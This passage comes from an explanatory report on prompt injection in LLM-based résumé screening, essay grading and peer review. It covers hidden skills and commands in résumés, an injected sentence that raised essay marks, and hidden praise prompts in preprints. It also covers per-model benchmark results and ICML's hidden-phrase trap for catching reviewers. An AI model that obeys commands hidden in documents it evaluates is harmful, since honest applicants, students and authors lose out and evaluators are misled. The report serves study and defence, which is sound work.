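Most of the hidden text contained no instructions, although Duke's article describes it as instructions to trick the AI. Data injection made up 90.5% of the cases in the recent set and 95.7% in the long-run set, and lists of skills were the most common kind. Other applicants hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement. That leaves about 140 résumés with hidden commands among nearly 200,000, or one in 1,400. The commands were simple and readable. The researchers found none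 of the computer-optimised strings, often meaningless to a person, that appear in academic work on prompt injection.

This complicates the idea that hiring, grading, moderation and the other fields share one vulnerability. If that vulnerability is a model mistaking part of a document for an instruction, few applicants in this study tried to exploit it. The rest relied on an employer acting on text that nobody has seen or verified, which can happen in any field but does not require an LLM.

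The two weaknesses also need different remedies, since separating instructions from data does nothing about hidden skills. A document check can catch both, but it costs money and raises some false alarms.

However, we can't tell from a count of attempts which ones do the most damage. Applicants seldom know what software an employer uses. As Zhang and colleagues point out, hidden skills are a sensible choice because they might influence either a keyword filter or an LLM. Commands may become more common as applicants start to expect LLMs. Commands made up a larger share of the recent set, although the two sets differ in source as well as date.

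Hiring may also be unusual, because job advertisements list the attributes an employer wants and an applicant can copy them. An essay question rarely offers such a list, so a student who wanted to cheat the marker would have more reason to try a command or flattery. The proportions found in résumés therefore may not hold elsewhere.

### What a sentence of praise can do

The hireEZ study did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview. The résumés included no record of employers' decisions, and the researchers did not test hidden text on live systems because that might have harmed real applicants. Evidence of an effect therefore has to come from experiments.

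Baxi and colleagues ran the clearest test of empty self-promotion. Adding one sentence of praise, or one command, to a synthetic résumé moved it up a list of ten. The researchers compared each résumé's rank with and without the sentence, and repeated each test 100 times with the résumés in random order.

When all ten candidates had five years' experience, praise improved a résumé's rank in 86% of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in 7% with GPT-4o-mini. A command improved it in 85% of trials with DeepSeek and in 60% with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek, praise raised a résumé by an average of 4.2 places, to between first and second. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, because the average starting rank among ten equal candidates is 5.5.

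In a second test, half of the ten candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. One candidate at a time added the sentence. The table shows the percentage of trials in which that candidate moved up.

| Candidate's experience | Model | Gain from praise | Gain from a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 places (59%) | 2.0 places (79%) |
| Ten years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 places (14%) | 1.0 place (49%) |
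| Five years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 places (41%) | 6.5 places (93%) |
| Five years | GPT-4o-mini | None (7%) | 2.6 places (46%) |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that real differences in quality weaken manipulation on average, and that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. "Occasionally" understates the effect of commands given to DeepSeek, which raised less experienced candidates by an average of 6.5 places. Even if the model had originally ranked all of these candidates at the bottom, their average starting rank would have been eighth, so they finished at 1.5 or better on average, usually ahead of everyone with twice their experience. Praise failed more often, but it tended to produce either a large gain or none. Only 41% of attempts succeeded, so for the average gain to reach 3.0 places, the successful ones must have gained at least seven places on average.

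Even this second test is much simpler than real hiring. The job required only five years' experience, so every candidate was qualified, and years of experience were the only measure of quality. Real résumés differ in many ways at once, which gives a model more information to use than one flattering sentence. Both models are also well behind current ones. The large difference between them is probably a safer guide than either result, because it means an employer can't know how exposed it is without testing the model it uses.

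The study also varied how many candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek, the benefit of praise shrank steadily as more candidates used it, and almost vanished once about eight in ten did. The benefit of commands shrank in the same way with both models. Some decline is inevitable, since candidates in the same ranking can't all move up.

Even when manipulation is so common that each cheat gains little, it can do great harm to the few candidates who don't cheat. Suppose a trick always lifts its users above everyone else, and eight of ten equal candidates use it. On average, each user gains one place and the other two candidates each fall four. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure the losses of honest candidates, and their models responded less strongly than in this example when many résumés contained the sentence. But at the rates hireEZ and Greenhouse found, most small applicant pools would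 contain at most one manipulated résumé, and the sentence worked best when only one résumé contained it.

Visible wording can also help an applicant who adds no praise. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* reports an experiment in which eleven models wrote cover letters and nine models judged them, with fifty candidates for each of ten jobs. The judges differed considerably in how much they favoured particular writers. After accounting for measurable features of the letters, the researchers found little sign of a further "writer fingerprint". The judges were apparently responding to qualities of the prose that other writers could adopt, and a document check would find nothing wrong with such prose.

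### Whether hidden skills and commands work

Baxi and colleagues tested praise and commands, but most real applicants who hide text add qualifications. Mu, Liu and colleagues also tested hidden qualifications in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025). They asked models to rate 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements as a strong, potential or absent match, then added hidden text and counted how often the rating went up. In ten of the twelve model configurations, hidden skills or experience raised the rating in 7% to 46% of cases. Some of the lowest figures may just be ordinary variation between runs.

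The other two configurations were versions of GPT-5 set to reason very little before answering, and hidden qualifications raised the applicant's rating in more than 80% of cases. When one of them, GPT-5 Mini, was tested at a high reasoning setting, the success rate dropped from above 90% to below 17%. An employer that reduced the model's reasoning to save money could therefore make its screening far easier to manipulate.

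Hidden qualifications are hard to guard against because employers want models that detect relevant experience wherever it appears. A model with better judgment may spot contradictions between the hidden text and the rest of the résumé, but if the two are consistent, it can't detect from the text alone that an applicant has invented something.

Commands in résumés are easier to defend against. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open-weight models on synthetic résumés. Three of them often obeyed commands in a résumé when nothing separated its text from the employer's instructions. Marking the text clearly could cut the rate from about 96% to below 6%, although one model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, kept obeying even with one of the stronger forms of marking. The paper tested fixed attacks, and an applicant who adapted to the defence might do better.

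Roy and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with the reasons they gave. When applicants or unauthorised staff tried to manipulate the models, 93 decisions changed in the manipulator's favour. In every case, the manipulation introduced a new problem into the model's justification, such as a missing qualification recorded as present. A recruiter who read the explanation without the résumé could easily be misled, and people tend to follow biased recommendations even when they have the application in front of them.

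### Success stories

The popular evidence that hidden text works is mostly anecdotal. A recent graduate told the New York Times that she had applied for about 60 jobs with her normal résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more jobs, and got six interviews. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 times. But if thousands of applicants try the trick, dozens will see similar results by chance, and they are the ones most likely to tell others about it. Other things may also have changed between her two batches, including the jobs she chose and the time of year.

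Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* retells a similar story from Reddit, in which an applicant, after months without success, hid instructions in his résumé and got an interview within a day. The blogger asks whether the prompts caused the interviews and answers, "Who knows." The story doesn't show that the employers used an LLM to screen him.

The evidence that these tricks fail is no better. Built In reports that recruiters think they influence neither the software nor the people who use it. But recruiters only know about the attempts they catch, and a successful one would give them no reason to look. A fair test would send real employers matched applications with and without hidden text, as economists have done with applicants' names to measure discrimination. It would also deceive those employers and might take interviews from real people.

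### When recruiters find it

Employers respond to hidden prompts in different ways. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants responsible, because she wants people who present themselves honestly. Some firms reject such applicants automatically. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, telephoned Tom Oliver after finding the hidden prompt in his application, and the two had "a bit of a laugh" about it, but Oliver did not get the job. Taylor said that some managers see such a trick as a sign of original thinking and others as deceit. Fame Razak received five interview invitations within days of uploading his altered résumé, but at least one recruiter turned him down after discovering the prompt.

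Lawyers who advise employers recommend caution with the software more than punishment for the applicant. *AI Prompt Injections*, 2026 guidance from the law firm Mintz, tells employers to inspect files for hidden content, ask vendors what defences they have, and keep people in charge of hiring decisions. The Ohio Employer Law Blog adds that an employer who finds an injection should stop the affected process, preserve the evidence and work out what the AI changed or recommended.

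Employers are also adding steps of their own. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half had added an extra human interview in response to fake and AI-generated applicants in general. The extra interview slows hiring. It may expose an invented skill, but only in candidates who have passed the first screening.

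Supporters of automatic rejection tend to overlook the risk of rejecting applicants who did not try to cheat. At the error rate in the hireEZ validation, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained no real manipulation. Some of the others may have come from people who downloaded a template without knowing it contained hidden text. An employer can instead ignore the hidden text and judge only the visible text, or ask the applicant about it, as Taylor did. Either would remove the advantage without rejecting someone for a formatting accident.

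## Grading student work

In the simplest form of LLM grading, a teacher pastes the marking criteria and an essay into a chatbot, asks for a mark and comments, and decides what to do with the reply. Schools can also buy software that does this for a whole class, and a few examination authorities use machines to score the work of an entire year group.

### How much marking AI does

Teachers have taken up AI quickly, but mostly for work other than grading. The share of US teachers using it in their jobs was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) lists lesson planning (54%) and quizzes (50%) as the most common uses in Britain in autumn 2025. Idaho Education News reports that a 2025 Gallup survey found grading to be among teachers' less common uses.

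Teachers who grade with AI often have no rules for it. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, describe a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers in February and March 2026. For grading and feedback, 58% received no guidance on using AI. Of those who received some, 36% said it encouraged them to use AI, 10% said it discouraged them, and the rest said it did neither. Probably few of these teachers have received any advice about prompt injection.

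Singapore's education ministry has its own tool, Markly, which helps teachers mark geography essays and give detailed feedback. The ministry is also piloting it for English, history and social studies, according to *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026). In England and Wales, the company No More Marking has worked with more than 2,000 schools since 2017. Its human and AI judges compare two pieces of writing at a time and pick the better one, and software turns those choices into a ranking and scores. Schools decide how much of the judging to give to AI, though the company recommends that teachers see every piece twice. In June and July 2026, 14 schools piloted its newer product for practice English exams, described in No More Marking's *Double Marker*, and 50 schools signed up for the next round.

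### Scoring engines that take no instructions

Large public examinations mostly rely on a different kind of machine. Texas scores written answers in its state tests with an engine trained on 3,000 responses, each scored twice by people (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The engine checks new answers for the characteristics that went with each score. The state's education agency told The Austin Chronicle that this is not "AI" in the sense that ChatGPT is. Nobody gives such an engine its criteria in words, so it processes a command in an essay as more text to score. Students can still game it with padding and rare vocabulary, as the BABEL essays showed with e-rater. People rescore at least a quarter of the Texas responses.

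In May 2025 the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) used an outside company's engine to mark a writing test that forms part of the country's literacy requirement. NZQA says the engine handled more than 55,000 assessments. A member of the public asked what protected the system against prompt injection, and NZQA replied in *Official Information Act Request* (2025) that injections did not affect its model because it had learned from human scoring. The conclusion is probably right, but the explanation is incomplete. A scoring engine is protected because it doesn't follow instructions, while an LLM trained on human marks might still obey a command.

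NZQA replaced that engine with its own model for the May 2026 test. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), a technical review of the new system, describes a small language model that NZQA trained to produce only scores. LLMs screen responses for unsafe or off-topic content and explain the scores. In a check on 1,000 responses, every response the screen flagged as off-topic was off-topic, but this result doesn't show how many off-topic responses it missed. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, advise some caution about prompt injection at the screening stage because an LLM does the screening. The mark would still come from the scoring model.

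Dong and Darr compared that model's marks with those of human markers who could not see them. On a 16-point scale, 84.5% of the model's totals were within one point of the human total. NZQA had deliberately picked difficult scripts for this comparison, so the figure doesn't describe the test as a whole.

### The Estonian essays

LLMs themselves have had a less even record in grading national exams. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on essays from an Estonian trial exam held in spring 2024. The test used 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays, each already marked by two people. The marking scheme has nine criteria, such as argument, vocabulary and punctuation, each worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. The researchers sent each essay to the model nine times,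 once for each criterion. Marking all the ninth-grade essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

The table compares the models' totals with the average of the two human marks, which was 16.1 in the ninth grade and 13.9 in the twelfth. The last column shows how often each model's total fell within the human range, which runs from the sum of the lower human score on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones.

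| Grade | Model | Average difference from human mark | Average size of error | Totals within human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 9th | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9th | GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9th | GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9th | o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12th | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12th | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
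| 12th | GPT-4.1, told to be stricter | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models were about as accurate as human markers and always stayed within the human range. The ninth-grade results give some support to the claim about accuracy. The claim about the range is wrong on their own figures, since even the best model fell outside it in about a third of cases. The range is also generous, because it is usually wider than the gap between the two markers' actual totals. In the twelfth grade, GPT-4.1 gave nearly five points too many on average, and telling it to be stricter made little difference. Such leniency seems common. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people.

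The LLMs had more trouble grading spelling and punctuation than an older statistical method. The researchers tested that method on five of the nine criteria, all related to language and presentation, and it did as well as the LLMs or better. The comparison slightly favors the older method because only it could award fractions of a point.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 twelfth-grade essays from a summary of the criteria and then marked them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 marks. The two human markers had given full marks only nine times in total across the 764 student essays. No person marked GPT-4.1's essays, so it's unclear whether they deserved those marks or GPT-4.1 overrates its own writing. Either way, a student who submits a chatbot's essay to an LLM grader may get a high mark without using prompt injection.

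### What one added sentence did

The same researchers randomly sampled 100 ninth-grade essays, gave each one an extra sentence containing a command, and had GPT-4.1 mark them again. Every essay's score rose by between 2 and 16 points out of 27, and the average gain was 6.43 points.

The average gain was more than twice the model's ordinary error on ninth-grade essays, but still well short of the maximum possible. GPT-4.1 gave the average ninth-grade essay about 17.8 out of 27 points, which left 9.2 to gain, and the command added roughly 70% of that. Weak essays had the most room to rise, and the one that gained 16 points can't have started above 11. Marking each criterion separately offered no protection, because the model read the command again each time it read the essay.

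The researchers tested only one injected sentence on one model, GPT-4.1, which is no longer current, and their grading prompt had no protection against injection. The size of the gain is therefore not a reliable estimate for a commercial product. But a teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot is unlikely to have added any protection either. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, found that students could still raise their marks from graders built on newer models.

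Karjus and colleagues recommend telling the model not to treat anything in the essay as an instruction, adopting the technical defences that others are developing, and keeping people in charge of the final mark. They tested none of these. They also suggest scoring each criterion with whichever tool performs best on it, which may improve security as well as accuracy. If statistical tools scored the five language criteria, an LLM would control only 12 of the 27 points.

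Another suggestion is to pair one human marker with one machine and have a moderator settle large disagreements. If a sentence addressed to the machine raised its mark by 6.43 points, averaging the two marks would halve the gain to about 3.2 points. The moderator might never see the essay, though. In Estonia's real twelfth-grade exam, a third person reads an essay when the first two markers differ by more than 30%, which would be about 8 points on a 27-point scale. A 6.43-point rise would not trigger a third reading if the human and the machine otherwise agreed. The human marker is the better safeguard, having read the essay and presumably noticed the sentence.

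### A student near the pass mark

Suppose a class of 15 students has one student on each mark from 8 to 22, and the pass mark is 14. A student on 12 has failed and is in 11th place. If she adds a command and gains the average 6.43 points, she finishes on 18.43, passes and moves up to fifth. Even the smallest gain in the Estonian test, 2 points, would have been enough for her to pass.

With a fixed pass mark, nobody else's result changes. But if the teacher gives the top grade to the five best students, the student who scored 18 loses it and cannot find out why. Five others each drop one place without losing anything they can see.

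A pass can decide whether a student receives a certificate. In New Zealand, about 15,000 students in the last two years of school received no certificate at the end of 2025 because they had not met the literacy and numeracy requirement, according to RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026).

Examination authorities know that errors near a boundary do the most harm, so they concentrate human marking there. Dong and Darr report that people re-mark about 30% of the scripts in the New Zealand test, some 16,500, and that around 10,000 of these are close to the pass mark. Texas now rescores an essay by hand when the student is one point from the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). These checks are a sensible way to deal with honest errors, which are usually small, but they are less suited to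 manipulation of an LLM grader, which can change a score by much more. The student in the example ends up more than four points above the pass mark, so her essay no longer looks borderline.

### Teachers, rereading and appeals

Language models are safer to use for classroom grading than for hiring, provided the teacher looks at the work as well as the mark. A recruiter usually knows nothing about an applicant beyond the application, but a teacher may have read a student's work all year, so a sudden jump in marks will look odd. The teacher can also reread the essay and ask the student to explain it, and a student caught cheating has to face the same teacher the next week. This advantage shrinks in a university course with hundreds of students, and it disappears in a national exam where the markers don't know whose essay they have.

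A student may get a mark and comments from the same grader every few weeks, whereas a job applicant gets one verdict from an employer, often without reasons. The repeated feedback helps students learn, but it also teaches them what the grader likes.

The risk of hidden text also depends on how students submit their work. Schools using Double Marker upload scans of their pupils' booklets, and a scan of a handwritten page has no separate text layer where a pupil could hide anything. Estonia plans to move its ninth-grade exam to computers in 2027. An exam system that accepts only plain typed text would leave little room to hide anything, but homework uploaded as a PDF leaves as much room as a résumé does.

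Appeals protect honest students. In Estonia's twelfth-grade exam, 51% of the 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 led to a higher mark. Students can also appeal against a machine's mistake, which few rejected job applicants can do. But nobody appeals against a mark that is too high, so appeals are unlikely to expose manipulation. Appeals also show how much human marks vary. In the trial exam, one marker gave an essay 19 points and the other gave it zero, although the researchers suspect an error in the data. When marks vary this much, six extra points could easily be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between markers.

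### The missing cases

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a student manipulating a real LLM grader. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a teacher who trusts the mark will not notice the manipulation, and one who does notice can deal with it privately.

In the best-known classroom case, it was the teacher who hid an instruction. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reports that Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, put hidden text in an exam question to catch students who gave the question to a chatbot. According to the Korean news site iNews24, the telltale word appeared in the answers of 32 of his 35 students. Two of them objected, and Gibson corrected the grade of one, who had been using dark mode and showed him that the hidden text had not been visible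 on the device. Gibson's video about the trap drew more than 1.6 million views, so many students must now know that a chatbot can read text they can't see. They could easily think to hide instructions in work that a teacher grades with a chatbot.

Universities and examination authorities hold most of the evidence that would show how often students try to manipulate machine marking. Their submission systems store years of student files, which researchers could run through document checks, as Zhang and colleagues did with résumés. Files from before 2022 would show how often formatting accidents look like manipulation. The most useful comparison would be between courses that told students a machine would mark their work and courses that did not. Document checks would miss commands written in visible text, so researchers would also have to search the text itself. People would then have to read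 a few thousand of the remaining essays closely to estimate how many attempts both searches had missed.

Finding out whether the attempts worked would require more than counting them. The LLM grader would have to mark each suspect essay again without the added text, and a person who had seen neither mark would have to grade it too. Dong and Darr recommend that NZQA have people mark a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, because the present selection can't show how the model performs overall. Authorities that use LLM graders could check such a sample for suspiciously high marks. Teachers who paste essays into a chatbot leave no central archive to check, so researchers would have to ask students anonymously whether they had tried to manipulate their marks, and ask teachers how often they read an essay before accepting the chatbot's mark.

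## Peer review: manipulation by authors and traps set by conferences

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers in the field judge whether it is good enough. Many authors post the manuscript online as a *preprint* while they wait. Preprints are public, so anyone can find a hidden command in one. This is why there are documented cases in peer review, unlike in classroom grading.

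### The papers found in July 2025

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints on the server arXiv, most of them in computer science, contained text hidden from human readers that told AI tools to review the paper favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Ten days later the journal Nature reported 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nikkei counted only lead authors, while Nature appears to have counted all of them, so the higher number of institutions isn't evidence that the practice was spreading.

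Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Several used identical wording, which suggests that authors were copying from one another. The idea may have come from a November 2024 social media post in which Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, suggested it to authors who were getting harsh reviews from LLMs. Lin's list fits that explanation, because six of the papers first appeared on arXiv before the post, and for all six Lin lists the prompt as appearing in a revised version.

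The true number is probably higher, because a search of public preprints can't cover the copies that authors send to reviewers. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) described a case from biomechanics. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, had found a hidden command in a preprint on SSRN, one of the four servers where Lin had found none. The published version no longer contained the command, but the publisher retracted the paper anyway.

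The authors Nikkei contacted disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST called the hidden prompt inappropriate and said the paper would not be presented at ICML, the machine-learning conference that had accepted it. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts, did not tolerate them and would draw up guidelines on AI. A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to hand their judgement to an AI, and in this view the prompt tested whether they complied.

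Some researchers who had not used hidden prompts sympathised with those who had. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had once received a review that still contained one of ChatGPT's remarks to its user. His first reaction to the hidden prompts was "that's brilliant. I wish I had thought of that."

Lin rejects the defence that the hidden prompts were meant to expose AI use, because every prompt on the list asked for something that would benefit the author. Someone who only wanted to expose AI use could have hidden a neutral instruction that left an obvious trace in the review. A request for praise is also a poor test, because if it works, the author receives a favourable review that looks like any other and has no reason to report it.

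ICML's organisers took the same view that month, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. They said that submitting a paper with a hidden prompt intended to win a good review was scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with LLMs. They compared it to bribery, where an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, another such conference, has since classed hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct.

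### How many reviewers use AI

A hidden command has no effect unless a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. Elsevier forbids reviewers from doing this, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it. Lin reports that 46% of the 100 leading medical journals banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed some uses and 22% gave no guidance.

Bans have not stopped reviewers from using AI. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in AI conference reviews written after ChatGPT came out. Li and colleagues cite a more recent Nature survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review.

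The most detailed figures come from ICML 2026, which received 24,661 papers and had almost 18,000 reviewers. ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use LLMs. Under the permissive policy, they could use an LLM to understand the paper and polish their own prose, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey conducted afterwards. Of 732 reviewers under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Of 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking the model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

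Some reviewers presumably broke the rules without admitting it, or ignored the survey. The organisers also ran Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, on a sample of reviews. It classified 47.8% of reviews under the ban as wholly or partly AI-written, compared with 63.0% under the permissive policy. These figures may be too high. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, the full study, cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified human reviews polished by an LLM as LLM-written. The true rate under the ban could lie between the survey's estimate and Pangram's, but even by the survey's lower estimate, more than a fifth of reviewers broke a rule they had accepted.

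The choice of policy made almost no difference to authors. Among papers whose authors were willing to have either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth, 1,686 papers, to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were almost identical. This may be partly because so many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, though the organisers doubt that this is the full explanation. The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation, because it compared two rules for reviewers, not papers with and without hidden commands.

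### What a hidden command does to a review

Researchers have measured the effect by having models review the same papers twice, with and without a command. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), one of the first large tests, used 240 papers from 17 fields. When a score rose, it typically rose by one to two points out of ten, and the average for most models was close to one. The command raised 90% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and 36% of those from the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score for 12% of papers and lowered it for 26%. The command may have counted against some papers, or the model may have scored them differently the second time regardless.

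Two studies from September 2025 reached different conclusions about OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. GPT-5-mini rated 54% of them as at least borderline acceptable without a command and all of them with one. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested the model on 1,441 papers and found that some commands barely changed its ratings, but others changed them substantially.

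The difference may be partly due to the reviewer's instructions, since a request only for a review gives the model less guidance. Zhu and colleagues told the model to look for weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and gave it a reference paper for each possible score. Lin similarly found in an informal test that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Keuper also tested commands that asked for a bad review, which show how much a command can change scores when they have room to move. Gemini 2.5 Pro already rated 94% of papers as acceptable, so a command asking for a good review could add at most six percentage points. A command asking for a bad review reduced the figure to zero.

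Li and colleagues published the largest recent comparison in May 2026. They had twelve models review 898 papers from three conferences (NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025), then added a hidden command to each paper and repeated the reviews. Their main results cover only papers that the same model had first scored below 8 out of 10, since those had the most room to rise. The table shows nine of the models. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the three conferences.

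| Model | Papers first scored below 8 | Of these, score rose | Of these, reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28–70% | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–47% | 75–77% | 65–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14–48% | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6–29% | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100% | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79–91% | 10–20% | 7–8% |
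| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99–100% | 8–22% | 0% |

The GPT-5 family and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted manipulation far better than the other models. Their advantage is somewhat smaller than it appears in the last column, because they are also stricter. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost every paper below 8 at first, some possibly far below. But their scores also rose much less often, and some of those small rises are probably ordinary variation. Newer models were not always more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash from a year earlier.

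These percentages do not measure how often a command would get a rejected paper accepted, because "low-scoring" means only that the model gave the paper a low score, and the conferences had accepted many of these papers. The lenient models were also poor judges before anyone manipulated them. Without any command, Gemini 3 Flash gave scores of 8 or more to 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers, although the conference had rejected about a quarter of that sample, so the command could lift only another 8% of the sample to that level.

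GPT-5-mini's good result also conflicts with Keuper's. Keuper counted a score of 6 as acceptance, while Li and colleagues used a threshold of 8. The different thresholds can't fully explain the conflict, because the command must have raised at least 46% of the scores in Keuper's test, compared with 10% to 20% in Li and colleagues' later test. The same model can evidently be more susceptible to a command in one reviewing system than in another.

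As with résumés, persuasive wording may still influence a model that resists commands. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, raised papers' ratings without hidden text or any change to the science. The average increase was 0.88 points out of ten with GPT-5.4 Mini and 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gal warns that inflated AI reviews could sway editors.

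### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML used the same weakness in 2026 to catch reviewers who had broken the ban on LLMs. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, asking any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and submitted its answer, the review would probably contain both phrases.

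The random choice of phrases makes this better evidence than an AI detector's result. Programs such as Pangram classify a review by its style, so they can label a careful human writer's work as machine-written. With random phrases, the organisers could calculate how likely a reviewer was to use both by coincidence. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review, among all those written under the ban, at one in 10,000. Someone also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

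The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews written by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

ICML's heaviest penalty was rejecting papers. The conference requires authors to supply a *reciprocal reviewer*, an author who reviews other people's submissions in return for having the paper considered. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role, and ICML rejected all 497 papers they represented, about 2% of submissions. (ICML at first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers in its post and later corrected this.) ICML had warned in its rules that reviewers who broke the policy could have their own submissions rejected, and the ban did not apply to anyone who had insisted on the permissive policy. But the rejections also affected co-authors who may not have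 known what the reviewer was doing.

The trap missed many of those who broke the rule. Reviewers' stated preferences imply that between about 3,200 and 11,600 of them worked under the ban, so the trap caught between 4% and 16% of these reviewers. In the later survey, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Much of the difference probably comes from reviewers who used a chatbot to polish their prose without showing it the paper. The organisers say that the method may catch only the most careless use.

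Models followed the hidden instruction in ordinary use, which is the important result for anyone who runs an LLM evaluator. The organisers had tested leading models shortly before the submission deadline, and most followed it more than 80% of the time. The flagged reviews came from hundreds of machine learning specialists who gave papers to chatbots and submitted the results without having seen the hidden text that the chatbots acted on. They did so even though the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

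A command to praise the paper might not have worked as well. ICML asked for two harmless phrases, and a model may follow that instruction but not one to change its judgement. GPT-5.4's resistance in the benchmark is therefore compatible with the success of ICML's trap. A success rate can't be calculated from the 795 reviews, because nobody knows how many papers reviewers uploaded. But the episode does show that text in a submitted document can reach a widely used model, change its output and pass unnoticed by an expert.

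### Objections to the traps

NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, adopted a similar method later in 2026 and met more opposition, reported in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The conference forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality, but lets them use AI for background research.

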